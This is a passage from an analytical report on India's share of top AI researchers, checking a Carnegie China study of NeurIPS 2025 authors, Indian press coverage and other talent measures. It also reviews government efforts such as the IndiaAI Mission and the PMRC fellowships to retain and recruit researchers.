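First degrees have become more concentrated than jobs. The combined share of researchers who took their first degrees in China or the United States rose by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by almost 5 more by 2025. The later rise may come from how Ma and Yang selected their sample. In The Economist's random sample of papers, China's share was 51%. If the United States keeps the same proportion of the remainder, the combined share for 2025 is about 66%, the same as in 2022.

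The study's subtitle, which describes the United States and China as "extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent", is close to the newspaper's reading. The two countries did extend their joint lead, but China accounts for all of the increase. The United States' origin and workplace shares both fell. In 2022 it educated about four times as many of these researchers as South Korea, and in 2025 only 2.3 times as many.

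The focus on the United States and China is also common beyond this study. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called them the two "AI superpowers" and described data, capital, talent and research as increasingly concentrated in a few firms and even fewer countries. "Number Theory" returned to the rivalry in November with the Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* (2026), the last part of a series on the AI economy.

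### South Korea and Singapore

About 2,590 people, a quarter of the sample, work outside the United States and China. Roughly 490 of them are in South Korea, which Herald Economy ranks fourth in its headline, and 271 are in Singapore. Together the two countries have about 7% of the sample, slightly more than Europe without the United Kingdom.

South Korea still has far fewer of these researchers than China, which has between eight and nine times as many, and the United States, which has about seven times as many. It isn't closing the gap with China either. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of NeurIPS authors with a South Korean first degree grew by an estimated factor of 2.6, while the number with a Chinese first degree grew by a factor of 2.7.

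The order is very different relative to population. For every million inhabitants, the sample has about 45 researchers working in Singapore, 10 in the United States, 9 in South Korea and 3 in China, although Singapore's total is far below China's. India has fewer than 0.2 per million, even if as many as 271 people in the sample work there.

The ranking of institutions is also less dominated by two countries, with KAIST in third place and two Singaporean universities in the top 20. That ranking may be more useful than national totals to a student choosing a laboratory or a company choosing a research partner. The two-horse description is right about national totals, but other countries can still gain ground, as South Korea and Singapore did while India's share of graduates was falling.

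### Does India fit the description of a preparatory school?

For the description to fit, India must supply first degrees, other countries must supply the advanced training and the jobs, and few of the researchers must come back. India clearly meets the first condition, with 411 people in the 2025 sample. The others are harder to check because the published figures for India don't separate graduate school from employment. An Indian graduate can follow any of four main paths:

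| Graduate school | Present job | Fit with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Abroad | Full |
| India | Abroad | Partial, since India also provided the advanced training |
| Abroad | India | None, since the researcher came back |
| India | India | None |

Meera, who has an Illinois PhD and a job in Seattle, is on the first path. So is Jagran's example, the Caltech scientist Anima Anandkumar, who earned a degree in Madras and then a PhD at Cornell. Jagran credits her with pioneering neural operators, AI models that can learn and simulate complex physical processes.

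In 2022, one-fifth of Indian-origin researchers had followed the two paths that end in India, and four-fifths had followed the two that end abroad. India therefore met the condition about jobs that year. It very probably still does, because its retention rate would have had to rise from 20% to more than 50% in three years for most of its graduates to be working at home.

The condition about advanced training is probably met, but this is unproven. Most Indian-origin researchers were at American institutions in 2019, some of them as doctoral students, and no Indian university publishes enough at NeurIPS to reach the top 30. This suggests that few of India's best-known machine learning researchers trained in India. But the published totals don't distinguish Meera from an engineer with a doctorate from Bengaluru and a job in California. If there are many such engineers, India is losing fully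 trained researchers, a larger loss than the school comparison implies.

The return rate among researchers who went abroad can't exceed the retention rate. Let R be the number who went abroad and came back, H the number who never left, and A the number now abroad. The return rate is R / (R + A), and the retention rate is (R + H) / (R + H + A). Adding H to the top and bottom of the first fraction gives the second, and doing so can't lower its value.

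At most one in five of the Indian-origin researchers who had left could therefore have been back in India in 2022, and only if everyone working in India had first spent time abroad. Some of those working in India must never have left, so the true rate was probably well below 20%. If retention rose as much in India as in China over the next three years, the upper limit for 2025 is 32%. The calculation covers only people who still publish at NeurIPS.

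### China sends more researchers abroad

China's net loss is 1,729 researchers, compared with an estimated 245 to 330 for India. About 1,830 Chinese-educated researchers in the sample work abroad, roughly six times the likely Indian number. If the description depends on how many researchers a country sends to American laboratories, it fits China better than India.

Ma makes a similar point about American dependence in his Washington Post article. According to Ifeng's summary, he recommends revoking the restrictions that Donald Trump placed on Chinese graduate students in his first term, because rapid American progress relies heavily on talent from China. The summary also mentions a leaked list indicating that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one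 degree from a Chinese university.

Those two figures are hard to compare with each other or with the study. Coming from China isn't the same as holding a Chinese degree, and 15% is less than half the Chinese-educated share of NeurIPS authors working in the United States, which is about 36%. National shares at the conference may therefore be a poor guide to who works at a particular company, but they do support the view that China is a major supplier of AI researchers to the United States.

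Both countries export researchers, but India loses a larger share of its own. Of researchers with a Chinese first degree, 31% work abroad, while the figure for India is probably between 68% and 80%. China was losing 63% in 2019, so the newspaper could have given it a similar label then. If India's retention rate did reach 32% in 2025, it was still below China's 2019 rate of 37%.

A low retention rate alone would not make a country a preparatory school either. Singapore had one of the lowest rates in the Asia-Pacific in 2022, but it has attracted enough researchers from elsewhere to become an important place to work. India is unusual among the large sources of talent because it probably combines low retention with few arrivals.

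### The size of India's contribution

Even if all 411 Indian-educated researchers in the 2025 sample worked in India, the country would still have fewer than South Korea, which has about 490. With China's retention rate of 69%, India would keep about 284, or less than 3% of the sample. Emigration therefore only partly explains India's low place in the ranking, because India also educates few of these researchers.

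The figures for the United States weaken the comparison with a preparatory school, at least if the phrase suggests that foreign laboratories depend on India. About 2,300 people in the sample work in the United States and have a first degree from another country. About 1,250 of them, a little over half, earned it in China. An estimated 210 to 330, or 9% to 14%, earned it in India. That makes roughly four to six times as many graduates from China as from India.

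India's origin share has also halved since 2019, although the number of Indian-educated authors very probably rose after 2022. The description is still a reasonable account of what happens to most Indian graduates who reach this level, but it is a much less convincing account of where the world's AI laboratories get their researchers.

### Other reports in the Indian press

Jagran's 22 November report is harsher than the comparison in the Hindustan Times column. Jagran writes that India trails on almost every measure, that the best AI talent it produces goes to the United States, and that it has failed to keep its experts. In its headline, Jagran calls China a factory for scientists and the United States the country that skims off the cream.

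Most of this describes India's position fairly. A caption describing India as continually failing to keep its talent is less fair, because India's retention rate rose between 2019 and 2022, and Ma and Yang give no newer rate in their written findings.

The claim about losing the best researchers also goes beyond the study. Ma and Yang count every author equally and don't compare the ability of those who leave with that of those who stay, so the 2025 figures can't show whether India or China is losing its best researchers or a typical selection of them. ThePrint's coverage of the 2019 data suggested that India's most selective group was almost entirely abroad, but that group probably included only about 15 people with an Indian first degree.

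Jagran probably drew on Ma's Washington Post article, directly or through another report. Both Jagran and Ifeng's summary of that article describe AI talent, rather than oil, gold or rare earths, as the world's most sought-after resource, and both use the computer scientists Kaiming He and Fei-Fei Li as examples. Ifeng's summary doesn't mention India, so Jagran may have taken its verdict on India from elsewhere or added it itself.

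A report can easily depart from the study's definitions, as the examples of Kaiming He and Fei-Fei Li show. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, so the study would count him as Chinese in origin and American by workplace. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the study would count her as American in origin and exclude her from the 57% whom Ma and Yang count as Chinese in origin. India's total would likewise exclude someone who grew up in India and took a first degree at Princeton.

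IANS said much less about India in its report of 12 October, naming it only once, alongside China and South Korea, as a source of highly skilled researchers for the United States. The agency didn't mention the fall in India's share or the absence of Indian institutions from the ranking, although it is based in New Delhi. Listing South Korea also gives a misleading impression of scale, since only about 135 South Korean-educated researchers in the sample work abroad.

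IANS took its account from The Star. The original was probably a New York Times article by Zeyi Yang, which The Straits Times also published as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one researcher "made the reverse move" to China. But the study counts people in China who took their first degree in the United States, about 42 in this sample. Some may be Chinese citizens who returned home after attending an American college, rather than Americans recruited by China.

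The agency also writes that the study suggests "foreign-born" scientists remain critical to the United States, although Ma and Yang record degrees, not birthplaces.

Reports can use the study's figures correctly and still leave opposite impressions. IANS reports that Chinese researchers continue to gravitate towards the United States, relying on the Chinese share of researchers working there, which rose. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), from Pakistan, opens with the claim that Silicon Valley's pull on Chinese researchers is "fading fast", which fits the fall in the proportion of Chinese graduates who work in the United States. Readers would need to check which of these measures lies behind a headline about Indians leaving or avoiding the United States.

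In Business Standard's *Bringing India's best and brightest home* (2026), former Indian foreign secretary Shyam Saran argues that India pays to educate its young people while other countries enjoy the benefits, an economic argument close to the preparatory-school comparison. Saran is writing about skilled professionals in general, a far larger group than NeurIPS authors. The Carnegie China study can support his description of where people go, but has no figures on the cost of their education or on what India gains from them through money sent home, investment or joint research.

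Saran contrasts India with China, which he says at first accepted that many students would stay abroad and later built research centres that could attract talent. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is a reason for some caution about the second claim, since few of the Chinese researchers they traced from American institutions had gone back to China.

### The study's comparison with Europe

Ma and Yang are milder about India than either newspaper. After describing how Europe has faltered, they write that "a similar dynamic seems to apply to India" and mention its lower share of talent, the fall in the share of Indians working in the United States, and the lack of a leading institution. They don't call India an exporter in these findings or discuss how many of its graduates it keeps.

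The comparison between India and Europe is accurate about the direction of change, since both educated a smaller share of the researchers in 2025 than in 2022. But Europe's share fell by about a tenth and India's by about a third. Among researchers who studied outside China, Europe's share rose while India's fell.

Europe also has a small net gain from migration, and Ma and Yang find it slightly more attractive as a workplace than in 2022. Stan emphasises that ETH Zurich and Oxford, both established research centres, have dropped out of the top institutions. India had no institution in that group before and has yet to build a research centre large enough to appear there.

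Most of India's graduates in this field work abroad, a fact that the Hindustan Times column captures and the comparison with Europe leaves out. MacroPolo had already called India a significant exporter in its 2022 edition. The label can mean something quite different in a broader count, as *India World's Largest Exporter Of AI-STEM Professionals* (Shinde, 2026) shows with BCG figures that also place India among the world's top three destinations for AI talent.

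## What other measures say about India's AI talent

India accounts for very few papers at leading conferences, yet it ranks in the world's top three in several counts of people with AI skills. These results can both be right because India has a great many graduates and engineers who work with AI but few researchers with doctorates. Its rank therefore depends mainly on how selective the measure is.

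### Lead authors at NeurIPS, by workplace

Besides its sample of first degrees, The Economist counted NeurIPS 2025 papers by the country where the first author, usually the person who did most of the work, is employed. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese bank MUFG, reproduces the top ten countries. China has 2,152 first authors and the United States 1,810, far ahead of South Korea with 244 and the United Kingdom with 230. Australia is tenth with 86. India isn't on the list, so it can have no more than 86.

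That ceiling also narrows the range for India's retention rate in the Carnegie China study. The top ten countries have 5,261 first authors, so India's share can't exceed 1.6%. At that share, India would have about 168 of the study's 10,280 researchers. Even if all of them had studied in India, the country would be keeping at most 41% of its 411 graduates, well below the earlier limit of 60%.

The calculation assumes that India has about the same share of first authors as of all authors. This may be unfair to India, because first authors are often doctoral students and India trains relatively few. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from a website that compiles conference statistics, covers all authors and gives a similar result. India is not among its top eight countries, so it has at most 455 authors, the count for Australia in eighth place. The top eight add up to 26,167, more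 than the 25,677 people who wrote papers for the conference, so the site probably counts people once for each paper. India's share is then at most 1.7%, and its retention rate is at most about 43%.

The two upper limits aren't independent, since The Economist drew on Paper Copilot's data. Both are consistent with the earlier estimate of 20% to 32%. The Economist counts people by working location. If that means where they actually work, an employee at an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru counts toward India, so India's low position can't be the result of assigning people to their employer's headquarters.

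### Authors, inventors and AI skills

India does far better in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. India had 50,460 "top AI authors and inventors" in 2025, behind the United States with 220,520 and just ahead of Germany with 48,520. The data come from Zeki, a talent analytics firm that identifies people by visible output such as research, datasets or new models. Zeki does not cover talent in China, so India's second place is not a world ranking. India has about 3.5 of these people per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

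Only 18.5% of the Indian group hold a PhD, compared with 42% in the United States and 51% in the United Kingdom. Another 34% have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, the largest share among the 21 countries in the data. Multiplying each country's total by its PhD share gives India about 9,300 authors and inventors with doctorates. By that count, India falls from second to fifth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada.

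The list of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 is an even stricter test. India ranks ninth with four papers, while China, including Hong Kong, has 56 and the United States has 46, according to a chart MUFG took from the same Stanford report. A paper with authors in several countries counts for each of them.

Stanford HAI puts India's net flow of authors and inventors in 2025 at −16.9, the largest net loss of any country covered. The figure is a 12-month rolling average of the number of people, not a percentage. The chart's unrounded values are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests they are monthly averages. If so, India lost about 203 more people than it gained over the year, or 0.4% of its total.

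ETV Bharat's *India Holds World’s 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) adds in its headline that much of this talent "is leaving for better opportunities". A net loss of 0.4% hardly supports that, although total departures will have been higher. The small loss is also consistent with the finding that most Indian-educated NeurIPS authors work abroad, because Zeki counts people where they are now, so those who left ten years ago appear in other countries' totals. One year's figure is also a poor guide to the long run. The average monthly net gain of the United States, for example, fell from about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

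The previous edition of the AI Index measured migration among LinkedIn members with AI skills and also found a net loss for India. According to *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*, the balance in 2024 was −1.55 per 10,000 members. This can't be compared directly with Zeki's figure, since someone can list an AI skill on LinkedIn without having published a paper or filed a patent.

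India does best on LinkedIn data, where it leads the world in AI skill penetration with a score of 3.0, as ThePrint reports from the 2026 edition. Roughly speaking, Indian members list AI skills three times as often as the global average for the same occupations. In the previous edition, India was second to the United States. The score measures how common the skills are among people with LinkedIn profiles, so it doesn't show how many people have them or how skilled those people are.

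Stanford's Global Vibrancy Index, which combines many indicators of national strength in AI, places India ahead of the United States for talent. Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) attributes this to skill penetration and AI hiring. The hiring figure in the previous AI Index was a growth rate, 33.4% in 2024, and hiring can grow faster in a country with few AI jobs than in one that already has many. India also ranks second in AI projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. This is better evidence of a large engineering workforce because it measures work people have produced.

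### Professionals who move between countries

The June 2026 edition of Boston Consulting Group's Top Talent Tracker, *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not*, describes India as the world's largest net exporter of talent and also places it among the top three destinations for AI professionals. BCG is a management consultancy, and the tracker ends with advice on recruiting abroad, which consultancies charge for.

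The two descriptions cover different groups of people. India is the largest exporter of people with at least a bachelor's degree. About 357,000 left India in 2025 and 132,000 arrived, for a net loss of 225,000. The headline of Shinde's article on BCG's figures applies the label to "AI-STEM professionals", but the 357,000 also include accountants and nurses with degrees.

The destination ranking covers only people with AI skills, of whom 315,000 changed country in 2025. India received about 6% of them, or 19,000, behind the United States and the United Kingdom. Its share grew by 1.3 percentage points, though BCG believes many of the arrivals were returning Indians. The ranking does not count departures, so India could rank high and still lose more of these people than it gains.

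BCG defines AI talent very broadly. A person needs only one skill from a list that includes data science and Apache Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets that many companies used long before the current AI boom. Someone who maintains a bank's Hadoop servers therefore qualifies. Among PhD holders who moved, India's share of arrivals was only about 3%, half its share among AI talent.

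BCG earlier estimated that India had 16% of the global AI talent pool, second only to the United States, according to IANS's *India’s AI market to triple to $17 billion*. That is four times the share of NeurIPS authors who earned their first degree in India and about ten times the maximum possible share of first authors who work there.

The rankings of universities differ even more. IANS's *India gains even as global mobility of skilled workers falls 8.5 pc* reports BCG's finding that seven of the ten universities producing the most AI talent are Indian. Carnegie Endowment has no Indian institution in its top 30. Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University comes first in BCG's list, followed by the University of Mumbai, Anna University and Visvesvaraya Technological University. All four award degrees to students at large networks of affiliated colleges, so they do well in any count of graduates.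 Carnegie ranks institutions by where researchers work, so a university can top BCG's list and still be missing from Carnegie's.

### Degrees relevant to AI

The *AI Talent Report*, which the US president's Council of Economic Advisers published in January 2025, found that India awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States. Because few countries publish detailed figures by subject, the international comparison uses all science and engineering degrees as a proxy. When the council tested this proxy on American data, about a third of the graduates it included were in fields with no particular relevance to AI.

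The Carnegie China sample has 411 researchers with an Indian first degree and 1,369 with an American one. If India awards more science and engineering degrees than the United States, its graduates are less than a third as likely as American graduates to become NeurIPS authors, assuming the ratio of degrees was similar when these authors graduated. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that China awarded nearly six times as many of these degrees as the United States in 2022, while Ifeng's figures for 2020 imply a ratio of 3.4. Chinese graduates therefore become NeurIPS authors at between 70% and 130% of the American rate, which is far above India's rate on either figure.

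A shortage of science graduates therefore does not explain India's small share at NeurIPS. Much of the difference probably arises at the doctoral stage. *Mapping India's AI Potential*, an older study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that India produced almost twice as many master's graduates in engineering as the United States but less than a third as many PhDs.

### The claim of 200 top researchers

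Rajan Anandan, managing director of the venture capital firm Peak XV, said at the IndiaAI Summit that India has barely 200 leading AI researchers, compared with 3,000 in the United States and 2,300 in the United Kingdom. Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race*, which reports the remark, gives neither a source for the numbers nor a definition of a leading researcher. The closest published figure is a 2018 estimate, cited by the Indian technology site FactorDaily, of 386 AI researchers with PhDs in India, out of some 22,000 worldwide.

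Anandan's figure for India is plausible as a count of one year's NeurIPS authors. If India's retention rate is still 20%, about 82 of the traced researchers work there, which scales up to roughly 205 of all 25,677 authors. But the same scaling gives 8,800 for the United States, nearly three times Anandan's number. Anandan also puts the United Kingdom at 77% of the American total, though it has 13% as many first authors at NeurIPS as the United States and 16% as many people in Zeki's data. None of these sources can have produced all three numbers, so the claim is better read as an investor's impression that India has very few such people.

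Anandan wants India to have 10,000 to 15,000 world-class researchers. By the same scaling, about 10,400 NeurIPS 2025 authors work in China, the current leader, so even the low end of his goal would nearly match China's total.

Anandan discussed the shortage at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, and Rediff (2024) quotes a claim from the session that 20% of the world's AI researchers are of Indian origin. For this to be true of NeurIPS authors, people of Indian origin who studied outside India would have to make up about 16% of the total, more than everyone with an American first degree. The claim is more plausible for a broad group like the one BCG used for its 16% figure.

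The table leaves out Anandan's figures because they have no known definition.

| Source | People or degrees covered | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors, by first degree | 4% of the sample |
| The Economist, in MUFG | NeurIPS 2025 first authors, by workplace | Outside the top ten, at most 86 |
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors outside China | Second, 50,460 |
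| LinkedIn, in ThePrint | AI skills listed by members | First, score of 3.0 |
| BCG | People with AI skills who moved country in 2025 | Third for arrivals, about 6% |
| BCG | All graduates who moved country in 2025 | Largest net loss, 225,000 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Science and engineering bachelor's degrees | More than the United States |

### What NeurIPS authorship misses

Engineers are the largest group that NeurIPS leaves out. Suppose a classmate of Meera's stayed in Bengaluru and builds voice assistants for Indian banks using freely available models. LinkedIn would record the classmate's AI skills and Zeki might find the code, but the Carnegie China study would not count someone without a NeurIPS paper. Including such people would raise India's workplace share more than any other correction. Whether to count them depends on the question, because they matter a great deal to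 India's ability to use AI but much less to the development of new methods. India received only 0.4% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so there is little sign that conference papers miss a large body of inventive work.

A single conference also leaves out research published elsewhere. CSET ranked India fourth in the world for AI-relevant papers since 2010, well above its position at NeurIPS. Counting all publications would therefore improve India's standing, but it would no longer measure elite research.

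Many of the people who built the notable AI models of 2025 may have no recent NeurIPS paper, since the leading companies do not publish all their work. Companies built 87 of the 95 models and universities built one, and the developers of 80 withheld the training code, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in the Stanford HAI report. Adding the models' builders would hardly change the number of researchers working in India, since 50 of the models came from the United States and 30 from China. It could well raise the number of Indian-educated researchers in the United States, since the low share of Chinese graduates among GPT-5's contributors leaves room for more people from elsewhere. No published count of Indian graduates appears to exist.

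Incentives to publish may differ between countries too. If Chinese academics are under more pressure than others to publish at NeurIPS, a sample drawn from the conference overstates China's lead. The effect on India would be small, since removing a quarter of the Chinese-educated researchers from the Carnegie China sample would raise India's share only from 4% to 4.7%.

India's total also leaves out Indians who took their first degree abroad, and their number is unknown. American data suggest a rough limit for those who went to college in the United States. Non-citizens received 11% of AI-related bachelor's degrees there in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. If the same share of the 1,369 American-educated researchers were non-citizens, they would number about 150, though the true figure could be higher if foreign students are more likely to go into research. If a third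 of the 150 were Indian and all of them worked abroad, counting them would raise India's origin share to 4.5% and lower a retention rate of 20% to 18%.

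## Why researchers leave India and what has been tried to keep them

Nobody appears to have measured why India's NeurIPS authors leave. The Carnegie China study records where people studied and where they work, but not why they moved. India spends little on research and trains few PhDs, and several writers argue that this drives researchers away. Since 2024 the Indian government has committed most of its AI budget to computing power and start-ups. Its AI fellowships have reached about 5% of their target, and its main scheme for recruiting Indian-origin academics from abroad only opened in June 2026.

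### Measured conditions and argued causes

Suri (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for Carnegie India. Suri argues that India has only a handful of well-funded places to do AI research, so its best graduates go to the United States or Europe for further study and then work there. Official strategy documents recommend more AI courses but don't address why top researchers leave.

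Suri gives figures for the conditions but not for how they affect researchers' decisions. India spends about 0.6% of GDP on research and development, compared with 3% to 4% in countries that focus on innovation. Low spending could help explain why so many researchers leave, but it can't be the only reason. China was already spending more than 2% of GDP on research in 2019, when 63% of its researchers in the Tracker worked abroad. India's retention rate rose to one-fifth by 2022 without a comparable rise in research spending.

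In 2023 Nature interviewed three Indian academics about leaving, returning or staying, and described a mix of personal, professional and patriotic reasons. In the same article the astrophysicist Somak Raychaudhury said Indians go abroad "by default" and hoped that large international projects with an Indian role would end the habit within 10 or 15 years. If habit matters as much as Raychaudhury implies, emigration could continue for some time after conditions in India improve.

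*India's AI Deficit* (Raman, 2026) puts the share of India's top engineering talent that emigrates at 62%. A rate for engineers can't be applied to NeurIPS authors, and it doesn't explain why they leave.

The conditions are easier to assess in the order in which a researcher like Meera would meet them.

### Doctoral places and stipends

Meera could first have stayed in India after her bachelor's degree, but she chose a PhD in Illinois. India produces less than a third as many engineering PhDs as the United States, by CSET's older count. In 2023 the government raised its standard stipend for new doctoral students to 37,000 rupees a month (about $425 at early-2025 exchange rates, which all conversions here use). American universities typically pay several times as much, although living costs there are far higher.

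The IndiaAI Mission is the main attempt to train more AI specialists. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, the mission is meant to support 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates.

Progress has been slow. Just over 200 students had fellowships after about a year, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. By mid-2026 the number was 686, at 178 institutions, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, a government text. That is 5% of the combined target with nearly half the mission's time gone, and an average of fewer than four fellows per institution.

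The PhD fellowships matter most for NeurIPS, and they may be further along. Vikaspedia gives a breakdown only for Tamil Nadu, where 32 of 162 fellowships went to doctoral students. The same proportion nationwide would mean about 135 PhD fellows, or 27% of the target of 500. Reaching that target would be significant for a country where perhaps 205 NeurIPS authors work.

The doctoral fellowships are only for new PhD students at the 50 highest-ranked research institutes, according to ThePrint's *IndiaAI invites nominations for AI fellowships for B.Tech, M.Tech, and PhD scholars*. Undergraduates get Rs 1 lakh, about $1,150, in three instalments for an AI project, according to Outlook Business' *MeitY Invites Nominations for AI Fellowships from Premier Institutes Under IndiaAI Mission*. Such a grant may help a student build the research record that wins a place at an American university, so it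 could raise both the number of Indian-educated researchers and the number who leave.

In its February 2025 budget, the government promised a much larger programme of 10,000 fellowships over five years for technological research at the Indian Institutes of Technology and the Indian Institute of Science. The fellowships cover many subjects besides AI. A student who started one in 2025 would typically finish around 2030, so neither programme can have had much effect on the Carnegie China study's figures.

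### Faculty posts and research money

Pushkar (2026), director of the International Centre Goa, writes in *Modi’s latest brain regain scheme arrives at an auspicious moment* that Indians who return with foreign doctorates often struggle to get an academic post at a good university. Pushkar adds that public universities outside the Indian Institutes of Technology can be difficult workplaces because of their bureaucracy, infrastructure and research culture, but gives no figures for either claim.

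The IndiaAI Mission allocated about Rs 990 crore over five years to three AI research centres of excellence. Suri calculates that this is roughly $7 million a year for each centre, and considers it too little to attract the best researchers, pay for enough computing power and buy data. Suri recommends investing heavily in four to six centres with globally competitive salaries instead.

The government has since spread its support across many small centres. By August 2026 it had approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and territories, and 22 were under way, according to a parliamentary reply reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). These centres may suit state governments that want practical applications, but they are unlikely to give India an institution large enough for the Carnegie China study's top 30.

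#### Recruiting academics from abroad

Narendra Modi's government had already tried several ways to draw on Indian-origin academics working abroad. The Global Initiative of Academic Networks (GIAN) began in 2015 to encourage them to work with Indian universities, and the Visiting Advanced Joint Research programme (VAJRA) followed in 2017. Pushkar judges these efforts "not very successful" and cites a December 2025 report in which NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, blamed limited flexibility and procedural bottlenecks. VAJRA brought academics over for one to three months a year, so its results are weak evidence of whether they would accept a long-term offer.

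The Ministry of Education's *Prime Minister Research Chair (PMRC) Scheme*, the official call for applications, describes a plan to place at least 120 Indian-origin researchers in government institutions by 2030–31, each for up to five years. The totals below add up the published unit costs for a full five-year term.

| | Young research fellow | Senior fellow | Research chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience abroad after PhD | Up to 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 years or more |
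| Annual fellowship fee | Rs 15–20 lakh | Rs 20–40 lakh | Rs 40–60 lakh |
| One-time research grant | Rs 1–1.5 crore | Rs 1.5–2.5 crore | Rs 3–5 crore |
| Five-year total, calculated | Rs 3.3–4.1 crore | Rs 4.9–6.9 crore | Rs 11.3–14.3 crore |

Careers360's *Education ministry plans Rs 14 crore grants for Prime Minister Research Chairs* cites an internal concept note with similar totals of Rs 4, 6.5 and 14 crore per fellow.

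The budget looks too small for the plan. The Week's *Union Budget 2026 backs PMRC scheme* (2026) puts the assured funding at Rs 200 crore. Five years would cost about Rs 396 crore even if all 120 recruits were young fellows on the lowest scale, and nearly Rs 1,000 crore on the concept note's figures if there were 40 people in each category. Later budgets could make up the difference if the Rs 200 crore is only for the first year.

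The effect on AI would be small in any case. AI shares one of the 13 priority themes with supercomputing and quantum computing. If researchers were split evenly among the themes, this one would get about nine. Even if all nine came home, worked on AI and kept publishing at NeurIPS, India's retention rate would rise by less than one percentage point, because about 1,030 of the conference's 2025 authors earned their first degree in India.

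A young fellow's fee and living allowance total Rs 20–25 lakh a year, or $23,000 to $29,000. Many American universities pay doctoral students more, though living costs are lower in India. Pushkar finds the offer unattractive compared with what China and South Korea gave their returning researchers. The call also does not mention a permanent post after the five years, which would matter to anyone giving up a secure job abroad.

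Pushkar nevertheless thinks the scheme has a good chance, because opportunities for Indian academics are shrinking in the West. Pushkar also counts private universities among India's new attractions, but the scheme excludes them.

Applications closed on 15 August 2026, after an extension, and the ministry doesn't appear to have named any fellows by early December. The earliest results will be how many people accept and how senior they are.

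### Computing power

India has delivered far more on computing power. The IndiaAI Mission set aside Rs 4,564 crore, or 44% of its budget, for 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. By March 2026, more than 38,000 were available through the mission, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

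The Press Information Bureau gives the subsidised price as Rs 65 an hour, about 75 US cents. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000 GPUs and a second phase of the mission with more emphasis on research, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026).

Academic researchers have only a small part in this so far. They had 27 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, or 14%, compared with 78 for government bodies. By August, 237 projects had a combined allowance of 9.3 million GPU hours, which all 38,000 GPUs running around the clock would use up in about ten days. This suggests that the supply of chips is no longer the main limit for approved projects, though it doesn't prove that chips sit idle, because the companies building large models may have separate allocations.

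The average allowance is about 39,000 GPU hours per project, enough to run eight GPUs for almost seven months and more than many academic papers require. For a researcher with a post in India, lack of hardware is therefore a weaker reason to leave than it was in 2023. The 2025 sample is too early to show any effect, because NeurIPS papers were due in May of that year, when much of the equipment was not yet available.

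### Research employers and pay

Few Indian companies do research on the scale of their American competitors. By Suri's figures, industry pays for about 36% of research and development in India and about 70% in the United States. Given each country's total spending, that means Indian industry spends about 0.2% of GDP on research, roughly a tenth of the American level. Suri calls the Indian private sector's share of AI research spending negligible.

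Multinationals employ 1.9 million people in India at over 1,700 "global capability centres", offices that run technology and other work for their worldwide operations. The centres earned $36 billion from engineering research and development in the 2024 financial year. These figures are good evidence of demand for engineers, but much of the work is product development that would never lead to a NeurIPS paper. On a visit to India in October 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, urged Indian PhDs to work on AI research as well as engineering.

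Suri suggests India follow the example of the laboratory that Facebook opened in Paris a decade ago, which gave French researchers a leading employer at home. Suri also wants India to encourage researchers at the multinationals' centres to start their own companies.

The government has mainly supported domestic start-ups. The Prime Minister's Office promised "highly skilled employment opportunities" in its announcement, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The mission chose four start-ups in its first round of support for large AI models, and by August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals from companies and other applicants. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

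These projects give returning researchers somewhere to build large models, which India barely offered in 2022. The number of researchers they employ is a better test of retention than the number of models, but the government doesn't include that figure in its parliamentary reply.

In July 2025 the cabinet approved a second programme, a Research, Development and Innovation fund of Rs 1 lakh crore (about $11.5 billion), to give companies long-term research loans at low or no interest. The fund is almost ten times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, but it covers many technologies. Such loans help firms that already want to do research, and judging by Suri's figures, India seems to have few such firms in AI. The fund opened only in November 2025, too late to influence any paper in the Carnegie China sample.

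There is even less evidence on pay. Published comparisons of Indian and American salaries mostly cover technology workers in general rather than AI researchers, a few of whom earn far more than their colleagues. Higher pay abroad is a plausible reason to leave, but no available figures separate its effect from that of better laboratories.

### American visa rules since 2025

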